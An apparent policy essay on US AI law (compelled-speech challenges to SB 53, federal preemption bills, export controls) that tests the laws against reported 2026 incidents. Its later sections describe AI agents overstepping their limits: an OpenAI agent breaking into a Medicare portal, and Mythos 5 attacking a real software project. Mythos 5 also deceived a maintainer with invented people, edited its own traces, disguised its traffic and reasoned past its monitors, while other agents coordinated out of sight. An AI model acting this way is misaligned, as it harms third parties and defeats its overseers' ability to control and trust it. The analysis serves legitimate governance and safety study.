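The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. If a law targets speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling goal and to choose the least restrictive way to reach it. Most laws fail this test. Courts are much more lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, such as the calories in a sandwich.

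*Kohls v. Bonta* also concerned AB 2839, which barred people from distributing deceptive election content. Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that California had good reason to protect its elections, but thought the state could do so with less damage to political speech. The exception for labelled parody gave Kohls little help, because a label of the required size would have filled his screen.

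*X Corp. v. Bonta* was a compelled speech case about the content moderation reports required by California's AB 587. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the reports would make companies state their views on contested subjects and that the reporting requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that requirement, but the duty to post terms of service survived.

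In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade association for internet companies challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The Ninth Circuit held in August 2024 that this requirement effectively turned companies into censors for the state. It sent the rest of the act back for closer analysis. In March 2025 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole act, and California appealed.

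In September 2025, in another case with the same name, the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of its addictive-feeds law and blocked only a rule about displaying the number of "likes" on a post. The ruling helps Adam's Law, which borrows its age checks from that statute. Rules about what chatbots tell children, such as New York's ban on giving minors "personal opinions", are harder to defend because they depend directly on what the chatbot says. It is also uncertain whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that it does, at least at that stage of the case.

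### A First Amendment case against SB 53

A developer challenging SB 53 would probably start with the ruling on the design code. Both laws require a company to describe how its product might cause harm and what it will do about it. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so a published risk assessment is arguably an opinion rather than a plain fact like a calorie count. The developer could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* to argue that a report doesn't become ordinary commercial disclosure just because a company writes it about its own service. xAI has already made a compelled-speech claim against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

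California has good answers to a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. The Ninth Circuit objected to the design code because the harm it targeted lay in what children might read, whereas SB 53 addresses pathogens, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The developer also writes its own framework, so the state does not dictate a message. Governments have long required drug makers and airlines to report accidents, and SB 53's incident reports go to an agency that keeps them confidential. Even under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is a far stronger justification than learning how a platform defines hate speech.

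The requirement to publish risk assessments is probably the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, since a court might ask why a confidential report would not be enough. The requirements that developers report incidents and follow their own frameworks look much safer. A law that copies SB 53 therefore carries less constitutional risk than one that copies AB 587, even though SB 53 and AB 587 are similar.

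### From a ten-year freeze to narrower bills

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while sparing laws that made AI easier to use. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, as long as they did not burden AI too much. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

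President Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge in court state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The order also threatened states with the loss of broadband and other grants. The White House promised not to target laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

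That June 2026 report found no sign that the administration had carried out its threats, but the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act that spring. States kept legislating anyway. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's frontier law, replied to the threat, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

The order also called for legislative recommendations, which the White House released in March 2026. According to CSIS, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, including future ones. Under the order, the drafters could not propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI.

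In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined preemption with federal duties. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training and deciding whether a model meets safety thresholds.

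Few people liked the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

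Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committee the same day, and it was still there in September. That month, Cruz was drafting a separate Senate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. The bill would also override state AI laws, but its exemptions were unknown because nobody had published a text.

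| Measure | State laws it targets | What it would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Almost all laws that restrict AI, for ten years | Laws that make AI easier to use; in the five-year version, also child safety and likeness laws |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" | By White House promise, laws on fraud, consumers and children |
| White House recommendations (March 2026) | "Cumbersome" state AI laws, present and future | Under the order's instructions, laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI |
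| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws specifically about developing models, for three years | General laws, common law claims and rules that apply from deployment onwards |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Duties on developers about catastrophic risk: disclosure, audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors and states' own use of AI |

### Would child safety exemptions protect the social media template?

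If Congress exempts child safety from preemption, laws modelled on social media regulation might survive while frontier laws are preempted. The best evidence for this is Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which expressly protects state laws for minors on matters such as "content promoting self-harm", "age verification" and "parental controls". This list closely matches what Adam's Law and other companion chatbot laws took from social media regulation. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is meant to preempt.

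Yet the exemption for minors changes little in this bill. The preemption clause covers only duties about catastrophic risk, so a law on children's chatbots would mostly survive without any exemption. Election deepfake laws, which have nothing to do with children, would also survive because they bind people who publish videos. The three frontier laws are exposed to preemption with or without the exemption, because they give developers duties about catastrophic risk.

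The June draft is a clearer example because it had no exemption for children. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reported that Obernolte wanted to deal with child safety in separate legislation. Most chatbot laws would still have been fairly safe from preemption, since they regulate a product that companies offer to the public. But the Future of Privacy Forum warns that a law requiring changes to a model's training or testing before release might count as regulating development. A court could then have struck down parts of Adam's Law, such as its pre-release risk assessment.

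Some laws about synthetic content were also at risk of preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected the June draft to override part of SB 942, California's watermarking law. SB 942 is framed around content harms but puts duties on developers, so a law's frame is only a rough guide to whether the draft would preempt it. A better guide is whether the law regulates how a developer builds and tests its model or what happens once people can use it.

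Child safety matters more in the politics of preemption than in the wording of the bills. The 2025 moratorium would have frozen popular child safety laws along with frontier bills that few voters had heard of, and Blackburn objected that states needed to be free to protect children. The Senate rejected the moratorium, which left California free to pass SB 53 less than three months later. Child safety laws, which have much more support from voters, had in effect given frontier laws some protection from preemption. If Congress now separates the two, frontier laws will lose that protection.

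Child safety may also be crowding out frontier risk in Congress. Stan reported that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety bills. One cancelled session doesn't show a general pattern, and Cruz was still working on the frontier bill in September.

### What would replace the state laws

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting federal rules in their place. The FRONTIER Act would replace California's template with a federal version that is stricter in several ways. Developers' safety frameworks would have to meet minimum federal requirements, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The biggest companies would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, a judgement Illinois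 does not require from its auditors.

The bill seems to count stolen model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. Violators could face fines of up to $1 million per day, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules.

The FRONTIER Act would also change the size thresholds. Larkspur, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, is too small to need a safety framework in California. If it had spent $1.2 billion on developing AI over the past three years, it would be a large developer under the Act, which requires only $50 million in revenue but at least $1 billion in such spending. A rival that trained an equally dangerous model cheaply could escape most duties. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, which they would need if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller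 models.

States could not fill such gaps with new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the preemption clause covers a developer's disclosures and does not mention its employees.

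It is also unclear whether the bill would displace existing state laws. Under the bill, states may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. A company would argue that this covers SB 53, which is what the sponsors intend. California could reply that obligations in force since January 2026 are not new. Congress could prevent years of litigation by naming in the statute the state laws it means to displace.

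State attorneys general would keep some older legal powers even under federal preemption. The FRONTIER Act would not preempt general laws that do not target AI developers, such as those Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on, and the June draft also expressly preserved common law claims. Preemption could therefore leave states with broad powers to sue after harm occurs but remove the narrower duties meant to prevent it.

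### Washington's claim and the states' reply

The first argument for federal control is that AI and its risks cross state lines. A company can train a model in Texas, test it in California and sell it in every state, and a pathogen made with the model's help would spread across borders. Federal agencies also have information that a state emergency office lacks, including classified information about weapons programmes and foreign hackers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and no state has anything similar.

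The other argument is uniformity. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defends the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). This is a weak argument against the existing frontier laws, because only three states have one, and New York and Illinois copied most of their text from California's. If avoiding a patchwork were the main goal, Congress would start with companion chatbot laws, which vary much more, but the bill would not affect them.

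States reply that Congress has not acted. Federal power over national security doesn't automatically exclude them, and a state law isn't invalid just because it affects business elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of that pork came from other states. Enforcing the frontier laws also requires much less expertise than critics imply, since an official can read a safety framework and check whether a company followed it without a security clearance.

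Congress has also learned from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely tracked the three frontier laws, and CSIS argues that state experiments should inform a federal law. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, Congress would have had no working frontier law to study. The states' case is strong while there is no federal law. It would be much weaker if a federal law set a strict minimum and let states add to it, but neither House bill would do both.

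### Federal action without a federal statute

The federal government acted on frontier models in 2026 even without a statute. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then considered requiring a government review before companies released such models. National Economic Council Director Kevin Hassett talked about releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government early access.

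On 12 June the administration used a much stronger tool. According to CSIS, an export control directive blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

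These events support the claim that Washington has powers that states lack. None of the three state frontier laws would let an official take a model off the market within a day. But export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they fit some frontier risks badly. They might stop a foreign intelligence service from using a model to find software flaws, but they would do little about a misaligned model that breaks into a computer system while its American developer is testing it.

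The public also cannot see how the government decides. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The federal approach in 2026 combined strong powers with hardly any public rules, while SB 53 is weak on enforcement but produces documents that anyone can read.

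The FRONTIER Act would limit such powers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's release or internal use over an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground. A future administration might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as the risk of foreign espionage.

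The Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile used older consumer law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and it reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Subpoenas can uncover facts that a company would not volunteer. However, the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and a deception claim might fail against a company that described its risks honestly, even if those risks were serious.

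Any federal bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats are set to control both chambers of the next one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to outlast the election, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

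## What the laws would do in four situations

How much the public would lose if Congress overrode these laws depends on what the laws can do, and the plainest test is to apply their wording to particular events. Texas's 2019 law on election deepfakes, California's SB 243 on companion chatbots, and SB 53 serve here as examples of the main families of AI law. Two of the four events below are invented, and are the kind legislators had in mind when they wrote the first two laws. The other two happened in the summer of 2026 and involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser.

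### The events

In Texas, the campaign consultant imagined earlier posts his faked video of a rival a week before the vote.

In California, a 15-year-old girl confides in a companion chatbot for months, and the company knows her age. When she mentions self-harm, the chatbot encourages her, and she later injures herself.

The third event took place in Australia early on 19 June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent was working on a request to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one government health body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI told the Australian government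 it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the access happened "during internal training and evaluation".

The fourth event was a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. To measure their full ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into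 accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%.

The table assumes that each law applied at the place and time of each event, but the Texas law does not apply in Australia or Britain, and SB 243 covers chatbots that companies offer to people in California. The assumption is closer to the truth for SB 53, which had been in force since January. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, and the law's incident definitions don't depend on where the victim is. The table also assumes that both models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, which they probably did.

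| Event | Texas's election deepfake law | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked campaign video | Applies: a crime, punishable after publication | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Chatbot that encourages a minor's self-harm | Does not apply | Applies: she can sue if the company had no adequate crisis protocol | Probably no report due, but arguable if a frontier model runs the chatbot |
| Medicare breach | Does not apply | Does not apply | No report due; the developer's own safety framework applies |
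| AISI test | Does not apply | Does not apply | No report due; the framework applies to Anthropic, and nothing applies to AISI |

### The video and the chatbot

The deepfake law clearly covers the consultant. He "creates a deep fake video" and "causes the deep fake video to be published or distributed" less than 30 days before an election, and he plainly means to hurt his rival. SB 53 would not apply, even if he had used the most powerful model in the world and the video had swung the election, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires death or serious injury to "more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage.

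SB 243 lets a company offer a companion chatbot only if it has a "protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Tobey and colleagues point out that most of the twelve state laws set the same precondition, which is stricter than a duty to respond to complaints. A company with no protocol has clearly broken the law, but one whose sensible protocol failed once may not have, since the statute doesn't require the protocol to work every time. The girl must also show that she suffered an injury "as a result of a violation", so her lawyers would have to connect the missing safeguard to her injury.

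SB 243 does not apply to either agent, because it covers companion chatbots, which must be capable of meeting "a user's social needs". The law also excludes bots used only for purposes such as "internal research, or technical assistance", which fairly describes an agent looking up medical spending.

The cell for SB 53 and the chatbot is the least obvious. One of SB 53's four critical safety incidents is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The act does not define loss of control, and this clause doesn't require 50 victims. If the developer had trained the model hard not to encourage self-harm and it still encouraged the girl to hurt herself, her family could argue that the developer had lost control of it. The developer could reply that it never lost control, because it could still retrain the model or turn it off. The developer's reading is probably better,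 since the act is about catastrophes. Still, the girl's injury fits the statute's wording for a critical safety incident better than an AI agent breaking into a government computer does.

### Why SB 53 required no report of either attack

Three of the four incident definitions require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe, and neither attack caused any of these. In a looser summary, the Future of Privacy Forum also counts loss of control that causes major property damage. The enacted text doesn't include this criterion, and adding it would not have changed the result here.

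The fourth definition, which requires no injury, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ..." of that developer. The Medicare agent got past somebody else's security, and the published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer and other strangers at length. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also disguised its internet traffic to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. None of this was "against the frontier developer", Anthropic.

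Mythos 5's conduct does not meet the definition because the model did not deceive Anthropic. The exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" is therefore irrelevant, and it probably would not cover a hacking test anyway. Even if Mythos 5 had deceived Anthropic, a lawyer could have argued about whether the conduct showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that attacks strangers' software to finish an exercise might show such a risk, although AISI's unusual settings would weaken that argument.

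Worse versions of both events might also have gone unreported. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had stolen passwords from thousands of people, or if the Medicare agent had copied a million patients' records, nobody would have died. A report would have been due only if someone could put the property loss above $1 billion. Part of the gap therefore lies in the law California wrote for frontier risk, and copying from social media law can't explain that part.

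SB 53 has some bearing on both cases because a large developer must follow its own framework, even for internal use. If OpenAI committed in its framework to monitor internal agents closely and did not, the attorney general could sue. Anthropic must describe how it uses outside assessors. AISI has no duties under the law because it did not train the model, even though it chose to allow internet access and omit the filters.

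### Five gaps

The same few reasons recur in the bottom two rows. The simplest is that nobody had published the kind of content these laws regulate. The Medicare agent published nothing. Mythos 5 fits less neatly, because it left public messages under false names, but California's 2018 bot law would not help because nobody was asking the maintainer to buy something or vote. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, which was worth doing, but malicious code does its damage when a computer runs it, whether or not a person reads it.

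There was also no outside user to complain. Laws on fake videos and chatbots depend on complaints from people such as a candidate or a family. OpenAI was the Medicare agent's user as well as its developer. Services Australia, which ran the portal, learned about the breach from OpenAI twelve weeks later. The software maintainer noticed that something was wrong, but he was looking at invented people and probably couldn't have told that Anthropic's model was behind them.

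Both attacks also happened outside any public product. OpenAI's agent was in training and evaluation, and AISI was running Mythos 5 in a configuration that customers cannot buy. AISI concluded that harm may now come from "capable agents operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting". SB 243 does not cover that setting, and SB 53 requires little more than description there.

It can also be hard to see what an agent has done. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI did not learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards. Those agents had coordinated through a secret message board. In the AISI test, too, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left. Legislators have given little thought to agents that work together. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector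 Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI and found that they rarely discussed risks from interactions between agents.

Searching the records afterwards takes a great deal of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It had missed a set of transcripts, and it found the fourth case, from January, only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

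Even a monitor that reads everything can miss an attack if the model has convinced itself that the attack is allowed. AISI's researchers call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave poor reasons. For example, it concluded that a project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did because the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify it.

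SB 53's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. The act requires no minimum level of monitoring, so a company that barely searches its records can go longer without reporting an incident and still meet that deadline. A company that searches thoroughly will discover more incidents and have more to report.

The last gap is that reports can come long after an incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of what the company called billions of training and evaluation runs. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, ten weeks after the breach, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August, eight weeks after. A shorter deadline therefore helps much less than faster detection would. The California report would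 have gone to the state's emergency agency, and SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victim.

OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tips from the public on 10 September. Staff found the message a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. By contrast, AISI's general security monitoring detected strange traffic on 28 July, staff stopped every run within an hour, and AISI published its report on 4 August. No statute required either organisation to go public, so the difference between a week and three months resulted from their own systems and choices.

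### Does general law already cover this?

The table leaves out most of the law. Hacking is a crime, careless companies can be made to pay damages, and consumer law forbids unfair and deceptive conduct, all under laws that don't mention AI. Hung and colleagues note the same limit in their own study, because a risk that AI documents don't address may still fall under a general statute. How much of the two attacks would general law cover?

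Computer crime law is a poor fit for the Medicare agent. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law, whose main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, assumes a human intended the break-in. Someone asked the agent to research medical spending, and nobody seems to have wanted it to break into anything. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's view that an AI agent can't violate hacking law but the person using it might. That rule works well against a criminal who directs an agent to attack a bank, but it does little about a company whose agent chose the target itself.

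Some legal experts told the Associated Press that a criminal case would face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack other networks (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Congress could change the intent requirement. Mills (2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the act to "AI agent operators". Mills's article is not the most reliable source, because it dates the Medicare breach to about September.

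Negligence is more promising, since it requires carelessness rather than intent. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker to imagine someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. The owner didn't want anyone hurt but knew it could happen, and so is responsible. The comparison may even understate the owner's liability, because courts have traditionally held keepers of wild animals liable for injuries even when the cage was properly locked.

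Whether a company could have foreseen the danger will depend heavily on when it acted. AISI said it never told its agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access) because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. That belief was fairly reasonable in June 2026, but after the year's disclosures it would be a poor excuse, which makes the next negligence case easier to win.

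But a negligence claim needs a victim who has suffered a loss and knows whom to sue. AISI found no real-world harm from its test. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the Medicare breach, Services Australia might never have connected it to a model in California. Data breach laws don't solve this, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people, and it can't do that until it learns of the breach.

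Consumer protection law has done the most so far, through Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry, and it has no computing threshold that could become outdated. However, both acted after the attacks had become public.

Lawyers have not settled any of this. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September, and that Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open question. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes experts and policymakers who want AI companies to face consequences but may not find a clear answer in existing law.

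The sceptic is right that the table understates what the law can do. General law can punish a company after a bad outcome, and that prospect should make companies more careful. But it mostly can't make a developer search its records, tell the state about a near miss, or test an agent before connecting it to the internet. If courts award large damages for agents' attacks, companies may do those things anyway. That would weaken the case for special rules, except for catastrophes whose damages no company could pay.

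### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

These gaps would matter little if loss of control were only a theoretical worry. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 recent studies and found weak evidence that AI systems could escape their developers' control. They looked at eight properties that would make this more likely, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a system's ability to copy itself to other computers.

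Three of the researchers independently graded each study on three points: whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would apply in the real world. Each grade was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A study with even one "insufficient" counted as "speculative" evidence. Otherwise, a study graded mostly "caution" counted as weak evidence, and one graded mostly "reasonable" counted as strong.

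Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". Self-copying was "speculative", because one study supported it and one counted against it. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, was "weakly implausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with four studies weakly in favour, one weakly against and two speculative. None of the 19 studies received a high grade for how well its findings apply to the real world.

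"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. The grading involved a lot of judgement. Stricter grading would make six of the properties speculative, while more generous grading would make strategic deception highly plausible and even reverse the verdict on situational awareness. Several of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so they seem unlikely to be biased towards playing down the danger.

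The review's more important limit is that it covers only models available up to mid-2025, and the attacks on Medicare, Hugging Face and the software project came a year later. Those attacks provide some of the evidence that the earlier studies lacked. In the experiments on deception, researchers often told the model to pursue a goal at all costs or put it in a contrived crisis. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and the maintainer was a real person on the real internet. AISI said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

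AISI's test was still odd. It was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake doesn't explain all the misbehaviour, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. The better defence of Mythos 5 is that it thought the exercise was a simulation. If so, it was confused about its situation and might be quite safe once somebody corrected it.

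Järviniemi and colleagues tested that defence. During long tasks, an agent works from a running summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

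Mythos 5 was not unusual. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. These reruns were also simulations, so a model that suspected it was in one was right. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but perhaps partly because it suspected it was being tested. The experiments therefore weaken the "it thought it was a game" defence but don't rule it out. AISI ran the original test and worked closely with Anthropic on the investigation, so the separate review by METR, an independent evaluation group, is welcome.

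The attacks don't show a model seeking power. The review was mainly about systems that gather resources and resist correction because this helps with almost any goal. Mythos 5 was working to finish its exercise, and the Medicare agent was looking for figures on medical spending. AISI's agents did not try to break out of the sealed environment they ran in, and they stopped when staff shut them down. The attacks of 2026 belong at about the mildest level of a scale cited by Uuk and colleagues, "deviation", which does little damage and is easy to stop. They are strong evidence that capable models will break rules to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that anyone is about to lose control of one permanently.

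Legislators can require reports of the first kind of event without settling the second question. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to respond proportionately and not take resources from better-documented risks, but they also recommend incident reporting, because laboratory studies provide little evidence about real use. SB 53 requires few such reports, so researchers depend on what companies volunteer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.
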